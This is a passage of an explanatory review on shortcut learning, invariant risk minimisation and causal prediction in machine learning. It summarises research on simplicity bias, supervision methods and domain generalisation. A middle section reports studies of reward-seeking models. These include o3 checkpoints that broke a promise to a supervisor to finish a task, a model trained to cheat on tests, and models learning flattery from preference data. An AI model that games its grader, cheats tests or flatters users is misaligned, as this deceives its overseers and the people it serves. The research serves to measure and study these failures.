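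Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This estimate is rough because it depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal.

On a rival view, interpretability research should aim for success on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not it finds the one true description. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success will carry over to new situations only if the tasks rule out explanations that would fail there. They cite classifiers that read concepts from sparse autoencoders but fail after a distribution shift. They also grant that different uses need different degrees of identification. A linear mixture of the concepts is enough to classify texts by sentiment, but editing one piece of a model's knowledge without changing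 the rest requires isolating that piece.

Isolating a concept such as sentiment requires data in which it varies separately from other concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts and can recover sentiment if the pairs vary enough. If sentiment and topic always changed together in those pairs, the method could not separate them.

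## What does training pick when a shortcut and a rule both fit the data?

Pooled data sometimes cannot show which of two features is stable, and then no training method is guaranteed to choose the right one. But even when the shortcut fails on many training examples and another rule fits them all, the network may still rely on the shortcut. Which one it learns then depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Researchers call the optimiser's tendency to settle on easy patterns simplicity bias.

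### A simple pattern and a list of exceptions

Lopez-Paz hypothesises that a network quickly learns a crude pattern that covers most of the training examples, then memorises the rest. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the other 50 swap the backgrounds. The network would learn to classify the animals by background and memorise the labels of the 50 exceptions. Its training error would be zero, but so would that of a rule based on the animal's shape, so training error can't distinguish the two.

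The network gets every typical new photograph right and every swapped one wrong, because it has not memorised the new exceptions. If the new photographs have the same mixture as the old ones, its accuracy is 95%, which could easily be mistaken for success.

The background alone can't account for the 50 exceptions, but a network could still fit the data by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Memorising becomes less worthwhile as the number of exceptions grows. With 500 of them, the background has no predictive value and the network would have to memorise half the collection. Memorising single examples is also harder when a model sees each one only once, as it does with much of the text in a large corpus. But training can favour a shortcut over the rule even when there is nothing to memorise.

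### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a network with two layers. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a network. After each batch of examples, it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the proof, every batch is new, and the data have the following form:

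- Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1.
- The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule is called exclusive or, XOR for short. Neither number on its own carries any information about the label.
- The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples and is its opposite in the rest.
- The remaining numbers are random noise.

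With λ = 0.1, the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the XOR rule is always right. Enough data would therefore identify the XOR rule as the better one. The network computes

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

where each of the p neurons has input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

The theorem covers training for about log(d)/η steps, where η is the step size. If d is large, the network is by then right on almost every input where the shortcut holds and wrong on almost every input where it fails. Earlier work had shown that such a network can learn XOR from about the same number of examples when there is no shortcut. The shortcut therefore stops the network from learning a rule it could otherwise have learned.

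Training goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** At the random start, some neurons have a shortcut weight whose sign conflicts with the sign of their output weight. A very short phase brings the signs into line.
2. **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the shortcut has a head start because the initial push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third number.
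3. **Suppression.** The network is now confident and right about most examples, and such examples hardly change the weights any more. An example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the network's margin, a measure of how confidently right it is. The pull falls from 0.5 at γ = 0 to 0.05 at γ = 3. The shortcut keeps growing slowly, while the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

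The third phase requires exceptions to be rare enough, with λ much smaller than 1/log(d), that their share shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. The theorem also assumes small initial weights and large batches.

When the share of exceptions stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary results, and these are more encouraging. In a simplified version with one neuron, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), because the rare exceptions then pull as hard as the many typical examples. The XOR weight continues to grow at the rate

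R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes about five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and 32 times as long with 0.1%. The rule wins in the end, but training may stop first. In a simulated network with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the XOR weights stayed suppressed. In runs with a large enough share of exceptions, several neurons picked up XOR after about 500 steps.

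More data of the same kind would help here only by making training longer, whereas a larger share of exceptions speeds up learning. This fits the part of the scaling view that stresses varied data over quantity.

### Features that are present but underused

In the runs where the network learned XOR, it also retained the shortcut, with some neurons carrying one feature and some the other. Such a network might need only a new weighting of the features it already has.

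In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by ERM on data with a known shortcut, such as photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Then they froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This method matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests. So the earlier layers must have learned useful features of the birds, even though the original classifier relied too much on the background.

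A small calculation shows how much the last layer can matter. Suppose a network's earlier layers extract a bird's shape, which matches the label 85% of the time, and its background, which matches 95% of the time. If the two signals are wrong independently of each other, the best last-layer weights are the logarithms of their odds of being right, about 1.7 for shape and 2.9 for background. The background decides whenever the signals disagree, so the classifier is wrong on every bird with a misleading background. Retraining the last layer on data where the background is right half the time reduces the background's weight to zero. Accuracy then rises from 0% to 85% on birds with misleading backgrounds and falls from 100% to 85% on birds with the usual background.

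LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that these methods assume the network has learned both features, an assumption that lacked a theoretical justification. Their own results support it when exceptions are common enough. When exceptions are very rare, the XOR weights barely grow beyond their random starting values, so a new last layer would probably have little of the XOR feature to use. Retraining also requires someone to recognise the shortcut and collect examples in which it fails, which is much the same information that environment labels provide.

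### When a larger vocabulary favours the rule

The rule is sometimes the easier pattern to learn. Li and Webb (2026) trained small language models from scratch on puzzles made of arbitrary tokens (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Each prompt gives one complete example of a pattern and the start of another. After "cup fox cup, sun hat", the right continuation is "sun", because the complete example has the form ABA. After "cup fox fox, sun hat", it is "hat", because the form is ABB.

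Li and Webb then biased the training data. In the fully biased version, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A model could identify which half the third token belonged to and copy "sun" or "hat" accordingly, without checking whether the third token repeated the first. At test time they swapped the two halves, so this shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

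Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the swapped test after fully biased training. Models with a larger vocabulary passed it, even though their training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut. The opposite happened with XOR, where the network followed the shortcut even though the data contained exceptions. A likely reason is that a lookup table for 10,000 tokens is a hundred times as long as one for 100, while the rule for comparing two tokens is the same for any vocabulary size.

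In a second test, Li and Webb measured whether the models internally represented the roles A and B independently of particular tokens. They changed each model's activations at the third token by the average difference between ABA and ABB examples, and counted how often its answer switched to the one for the other pattern. The rate fell from 98% with unbiased data to almost zero with fully biased data, so passing the swapped test does not prove that a model has the symbolic mechanism.

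Another shortcut could explain both results. A model could answer with whichever query token belongs to the same half of the vocabulary as the third token, without comparing the third token with the first. This works both in training and after the swap, because all the tokens change halves together. Changing the activations might then fail to flip the answer because they encode the halves of the vocabulary rather than the roles. Prompts in which both query tokens come from the same half would distinguish this shortcut from the real rule.

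The results on unbiased data are clearer. The table shows how the flip rate rose with variety, measured when the models first became accurate in the vocabulary and rule experiments:

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary, two patterns | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

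When Li and Webb kept training the models with small vocabularies long after they had become accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply as well. As in the XOR simulations, a better solution replaced the early one only after more training. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, so the effect did not depend on the Transformer design. But these are small models trained on artificial puzzles, and they reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier work had found in large language models.

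### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Later stages of training favor some of the patterns that a model acquired from text over others. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a model for a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or for each correct step (process supervision). Under outcome supervision, a shortcut that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

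Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, using 472 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Another language model rewrote each problem with a changed rule, for instance that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The shortcut is to apply the familiar rules from memory. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule.

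| Model | Supervision | Ordinary rules | Changed rules | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 |

Models trained with process supervision and outcome supervision perform almost equally well on ordinary problems, so a developer who tested only on such problems would see little reason to pay for process supervision. When given a new rule, models trained with outcome supervision often restated it correctly but then calculated using the old one.

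Chen and colleagues also looked inside two of the models, using problems in which a familiar symbol stood for a different operation, such as "+" for multiplication. With outcome supervision, a simple classifier could identify the symbol from the activations but did little better than chance at identifying the operation. With process supervision, it could identify the operation from activations in the deeper layers. If the information is missing after outcome supervision, retraining the last layer would not be enough. But a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and these measurements come from one run per model.

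Chen and colleagues argue that scale does not solve the problem, because under outcome supervision the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more accuracy than the smaller one when the rules changed. The evidence is weak because the larger model was more accurate under both sets of rules, and each model kept about 55% of its ordinary accuracy after the change.

Their theory adds less than the experiment. It assumes that the shortcut predicts the reward so well in training that sound reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. It follows almost directly that training will tend towards the shortcut. A second result shows that the loss in new situations is at least (1 − η)·δ, where η is the share of kinds of problem on which the shortcut works and δ is the lowest average loss on the other kinds. If the shortcut works on 70% of kinds and fails half the time on the rest,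 the error is at least 15%, however many examples of the familiar kinds the developers add.

Chen and colleagues say little about how they trained the models, so it is unclear whether the process supervision included problems with changed rules. If it did, the advantage would be much less surprising. Process supervision also requires a reliable check of each step, which is expensive and, for many tasks outside mathematics, unavailable.

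### Length and flattery in preference training

Developers also train models on human preferences between pairs of responses. People tend to prefer responses that are longer or that agree with them, so a model can learn to be wordy or flattering instead of helpful. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study this in direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. In their simplified model, a response's score is a weighted sum of core features, which determine its quality, and spurious ones.

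Training can give weight to a spurious feature such as length for two reasons. Longer responses may win more often on average. They may also tend to be more accurate, so that training attributes some of accuracy's effect to length. Collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not remove the problem, because both patterns are properties of that distribution.

A remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. If each response in a tie counts as the winner half the time, the loss on the pair is

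−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and m is the difference between the scores that the model gives to the two responses. The loss is lowest at m = 0, where the model is indifferent. Ties work like an added environment in which length predicts nothing.

Some ties have much more effect than others. The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), so for the same difference in length, a tie with m = 2 pushes almost eight times as hard as one with m = 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties on which the model has the strongest preference or, when they have enough compute, the ties they predict will most reduce its reliance on the spurious feature. In tests that included large language models, the selected ties reduced this reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

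Someone still has to decide that length is spurious and produce two versions of a response that differ only in length. Such pairs are feasible to make for padding but much harder to make for flattery, because removing agreement can change the response's content.

### Why variety can favour the wrong invariant

Each of these remedies adds situations in which the shortcut fails. This approach doesn't work when the shortcut is to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that rates a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A model that takes this shortcut is called a reward-seeker.

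Suppose developers train a model in three environments, and the grader rewards what the user wants in 98%, 90% and 80% of cases. A model that always does what the user wants earns the reward at those rates, while one that always does what the grader rewards earns it every time. The link between the user's wishes and the reward varies across environments, as the link between cows and grass did, but the link between the grader's approval and the reward stays the same, so the user's wishes count as the shortcut under the criterion of invariant risk minimisation.

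Better graders remove this advantage but do not reverse it. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, the two models behave identically and training cannot distinguish them. An ordinary shortcut is easier to expose. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and that learned to run to the right. Moving the coin would have exposed this shortcut, because the agent would have lost its reward. But developers cannot add an environment in which correctly predicting the grader loses reward, because the grader's score is the reward.

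Variety in training tasks may also make reward-seeking easier to learn. If 10,000 training episodes are split equally among 100 kinds of task, a habit that works in only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 episodes, while a strategy that works in every kind can be reinforced in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, a post on a mathematical toy model, uses similar reasoning to propose that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at the start, if training is diverse enough.

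Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements would give researchers a shared way to compare and test those arguments.

The argument from variety also applies to strategies other than reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, also works across many environments. Careful reading and a real concern for what the user wants would spread for the same reason. Variety removes narrow habits, but which general strategy replaces them depends on how accurate the graders are and on what the model already tends to do. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer"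 dynamics. For example, if two strategies both earn high rewards, training more often reinforces the one that the model already uses more. The general strategy also need not aim at reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several closely related motives are at least about as plausible.

### Measuring reward-seeking

To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

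They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. It did so at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in points |
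|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, which suggests that later versions had not merely become easier to influence with documents. However, the size of the trend varied from test to test, and all the o3 results come from a single run.

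In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points and the other version by 86. The training had rewarded one specific kind of cheating, but the model became more sensitive to graders' preferences in general.

These results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but not that variety was the reason. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later versions from one run, rather than runs with more and less varied tasks.

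### Training that transfers and training that does not

Developers can also try to teach a model the right general strategy directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training on cases much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma itself. It also helped to train on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories in which AI systems behave well.

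The first method's failure resembles shortcut learning, since a model can fit a narrow set of cases with a narrow pattern. The advice may transfer better because it has to include reasons, which apply to more situations than any one choice does. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues are consistent with this, since explanations determined which feature a network used when the rewards did not.

Transfer also seems to depend on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness, using realistic scenarios, improved performance on a broad range of tests. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subject areas outside its training and resisted prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien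 suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Good scores on new tests are still ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model will also behave well on a test it recognises. Researchers could give models that score well opposite beliefs about what their graders reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. This would help to show whether the models' good behaviour depends on those beliefs.

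## Do causal predictors do better in new domains?

On most of the real data used to test whether causal predictors do better in new domains, predictors that use every available feature have done at least as well. Researchers who try to remove shortcuts usually assume that a model will do better in new situations if it relies on causes rather than shortcuts. Theory supports this assumption for the worst case.

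### What the theory promises

Suppose a target Y depends on its direct causes through a rule with parameters θ_causal, plus noise. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the guarantee for this rule as

error of θ_causal in the test domain ≤ min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

Here f_θ is a predictor with parameters θ, and Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features X can produce, however extreme. The right-hand side is the lowest worst-case error that any predictor of this form can achieve. The guarantee requires that the features include every direct cause of Y, that those causes produce Y in the same way everywhere, and that the test domain differs from training only by interventions on the features.

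The predictor with the lowest worst-case error can still do badly when the shift is mild. In the earlier three-variable system with e² = 9, the rule that uses only the cause has an error of 9, ten times the 0.90 of the rule 0.1·X1 + 0.9·X2. If an intervention sets X2 to a constant, X2 no longer carries information about Y, and the two-input rule's error rises to at least 16.3. But many real shifts change a variable only slightly. If an intervention adds a constant a to X2, the two-input rule's error is 0.90 + 0.81a², which stays below 9 until a exceeds about 3.2, roughly three quarters of X2's standard deviation.

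Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations with causes and effects of the target and merely correlated features. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in new domains, except when a strong shift affected only the target's effects. In that case, the causal predictor was more accurate.

### The image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the researchers who had proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), ran the first large comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a common test with nine training methods and seven image collections. They hid one domain at a time, such as cartoons or sketches, and trained on the others. They tried the same number of combinations of settings for each method and trained 45,900 networks in total.

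The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven collections:

| Basis for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| One training domain held out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one percentage point on average. ERM also did better than other researchers' published results for more elaborate methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected this was because they had given ERM a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning.

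Colored MNIST, where colour is a shortcut for a digit's label, was the main exception. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using examples from the test domain, but both scored about 52% when the examples came from the training domains. IRM could find a better rule, but examples from the training domains were not enough to identify the settings that would produce it.

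Colored MNIST was also the only dataset in which the domain changed the relation between image and label. In the other six, the domains differed mainly in their images, so the invariance methods had few unstable relations to remove. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that these methods are not a general improvement on ERM, but weaker evidence about what happens when a shortcut reverses.

### Sixteen tasks with interpretable features

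In an image, it is hard to say which features are causes. Nastl and Hardt used tables of data about people, patients and colleges instead, where each column has a meaning, such as age or occupation. They studied 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and consulted research and a medical practitioner to sort the features into overlapping classes:

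- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- **Arguably causal features** include all the causal ones, plus features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal features** are almost certainly effects of the target.

Two of the tasks show what this meant in practice:

| | Income | Diabetes |
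|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis |
| What differs between domains | US region (test: New England) | Race |
| All features | 23 | 25 |
| Causal | 4: age, sex, race, place of birth | 4: education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | 15, including education and occupation | 17, including weight and diet |
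| Anti-causal | 3, including state insurance for people on low incomes | 6, including high blood pressure |

Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features and kept the most accurate one in the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In 7 tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer every time.

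Models often lost significantly less accuracy on moving to a new domain when they used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. This counts against the defence that causal predictors may start with lower accuracy but lose less of it. The loss was smaller with the causal features in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because the model always gave the majority answer.

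Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the target, to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. High blood pressure, for example, is classed here as an effect of diabetes, and it can help identify people who have the disease.

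Eight tasks had enough training domains to test two methods that look for invariance automatically, IRM and risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between domains. Neither did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Their results usually fell between those of ordinary models with the causal features and those with the arguably causal ones. This could mean that they had found something like the causes, or only that they predicted poorly.

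Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets in most tasks. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. All those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

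Causal reasoning should help in some cases. In a well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records could class patients with asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home. Its prediction is accurate as long as hospitals keep sending these patients to intensive care, but it would be dangerous to use it as a reason to send them home.

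### Were the supposed causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results do not contradict the theory, because its conditions did not hold. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors: income, public health insurance and voting. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal showed the largest concept shifts, meaning that their relation to the target changed most between domains. For income, these included race and place of birth. Many of the non-causal features had hardly shifted, so they gave models reliable information.

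Because a full set of causes should keep the same relation to the target across domains, Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or the data left out some common causes. Nastl and Hardt's results offer some support for this. They ran invariant causal prediction, which looks for subsets of features with a stable relation to the target, on six tasks. In four, no subset passed the test and the method rejected the model, though a non-linear relation can also lead to this. The method identified causes in only one task, unemployment, and one of them was whether the person had worked in the past week, which is an effect of being unemployed.

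Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation to show when a causal predictor wins. They generated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, b holds their weights, and s controls their relation to y. They trained with s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, linear regression on all the features did better. When s was −1, regression on x alone did better.

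The ranking can flip well before a full reversal. Suppose r is a single feature, independent of x, with variance 1 and weight 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The rule that uses both features then has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the rule that uses only x has an error of 1 + s².

| Value of s in the test data | Rule with both features | Rule with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 2 |
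| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

So the rule that uses x alone does better once the other relation loses more than half its strength. But if the formula describes how the data arise, r is a direct cause of y, and its effect changes. The simulation therefore shows the undisputed point that stable features do better than unstable ones, and does not really compare causes with non-causes.

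Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether the causal features were stable before using them. That check requires data from several domains, and it would select features for their stability, whether or not they were causes. The criticism therefore supports relying on invariance more than it supports relying on causal knowledge.

Nastl and Hardt can still claim that expert judgements about causes did not improve predictions in any of 16 realistic tasks, and that advocates of causal methods should now supply real data on which those methods work. Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody has refuted its guarantee, since the conditions for it were probably not met. But if those conditions rarely hold and users cannot check them in advance, the guarantee does little to help them choose features.

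### Why extra features help when causes are hidden

A third explanation is consistent with both the theory and the results. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the success of models that use all the features to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between environments. It proves that good predictions in a new environment then require relations specific to that environment as well as invariant ones. Features that carry information about the hidden causes make such predictions easier, even if they neither affect the target nor result from it.

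Sunglasses were a feature of this kind in the earlier ice cream example, because they indicated sunshine. Employer health insurance may play a similar role in the income task. Nastl and Hardt did not classify it as a cause of income, but removing it significantly lowered accuracy in New England. They suggest that it reflects a person's economic and social circumstances.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation of this explanation, give accuracies in new environments for Nastl and Hardt's classes of features:

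| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

In familiar environments, XGBoost scored 81.2% with the causal features and 85.2% with all features. In new environments, its score fell by 11 points with the causal features and by 8 with all features. Most of the benefit of using all features came from the arguably causal ones, some of which are probably real causes that the strict class left out. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using too few features than against using causal ones.

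### Invariance training on text

Text classifiers can also rely either on features that predict well now or on features that will keep predicting well. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text classification. They used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers, once with ERM and once with IRM.

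They created shortcuts in three ways. In one, the label determined a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", that they inserted before common words throughout a book review. In another, a hidden common cause influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they kept more of the texts in which a feature happened to agree with the label. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed in the test. Four of the nine combinations of task and shortcut gave these accuracies:

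| Task and source of the shortcut | ERM, familiar | IRM, familiar | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful book reviews, label | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| News topics, hidden common cause | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Film genres, selection | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |
| Film genres, hidden common cause | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

IRM was more accurate in all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on familiar data. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often shortcuts reverse. IRM would have the higher average accuracy on the book reviews if reversals made up more than about 9% of cases, and on film genres with a hidden common cause if they made up more than about 24%.

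These conditions suited IRM because there was one designed shortcut, its strength differed between environments, and the classifier was linear. The theorems about too few environments and non-linear features were therefore of little concern. Like Arjovsky and colleagues before them, Grunenwald and colleagues used accuracy under the reversed shortcut to choose the strength of the IRM penalty.

IRM's advantage also depended on how noisy the labels were. The search for the penalty strength included tests on news topics with the inserted words. At the strength the researchers later adopted, IRM scored 73.3% on reversed data with no wrong labels added, compared with 80.7% for ERM. With 25% wrong labels, IRM rose to 80.5% and ERM fell to 30.9%. The shortcut does less to reduce ERM's training error when the text itself predicts the label well. In the same search, ERM beat IRM in every test with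 a hidden common cause, which is hard to reconcile with IRM's wins in the main experiment.

Two further tests used more natural shortcuts. In one, gender helped to predict profession in a collection of biographies. The researchers resampled the texts so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. IRM's advantage was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the rest of the biography gives fewer clues.

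The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57% when it conflicted. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, to 73% and 67%, but lowered accuracy on reviews without an inserted name from 76% to 72%. A weaker penalty kept overall test accuracy about the same as ERM's but removed only part of the dependence on names.

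The benefits have been smaller in naturally occurring environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yana Dranker and colleagues in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, but helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

One reason for IRM's weak record, according to Lopez-Paz, is that each label supplies only a few bits of information. A choice among four news topics, for example, supplies at most two bits. Predicting a missing word supplies more, and Peyrard and colleagues applied invariance training to that task, using DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Besides the Wikipedia code experiment described earlier, they tested gender bias, using ordinary text as one environment and text with all the gendered words swapped as the other. Ordinary training removed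 the bias only when the two environments were about equal in size. Invariance training did as well when the swapped text was only a tenth as large as the original. Part of this advantage may come from rebalancing, because the method gives each environment the same number of training steps.

Their most realistic test used the Pile, a collection of text from 20 sources such as news, film subtitles and scientific papers. They continued training the models on 11 sources and tested them on the other 9. For DistilBERT, invariance training reduced perplexity on the unfamiliar sources from 31.5 to 30.3, an improvement of about 4%. On the familiar sources, perplexity fell from 26.0 to 20.3, or 22%. If the method worked by giving up unstable relations, it should have helped most on unfamiliar text, so much of the benefit probably came from something else. A version that only averaged several output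 layers, without the special training schedule, reduced perplexity on familiar text to 22.3. On a standard set of language tasks, the full method raised DistilBERT's average score from 72.1 to 72.5.

None of these language experiments used a model close to current size. DistilBERT has about a thousandth as many parameters as Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Peyrard and colleagues warn that large models may behave differently. A larger network might already infer a text's source and adapt to it, so invariance training would help less.

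## Which changes should leave an answer alone, and do language models pass the test?

Anyone can test a language model's stability without retraining it, by changing a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. But the result means little until we decide which prompt changes should affect the answer. Nozick's admissible transformations raised the general form of this problem, which also affects Lopez-Paz's proposal to keep only what a model's answers share across contexts.

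### An attribute that should make no difference

In 2021, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a precise definition for text. Let f(X) be a model's prediction from a text X, and let Z be an attribute that should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

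f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If Z is the type of restaurant, for instance, the model should predict the same sentiment for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". The definition concerns single texts, so it differs from IRM's invariance across environments.

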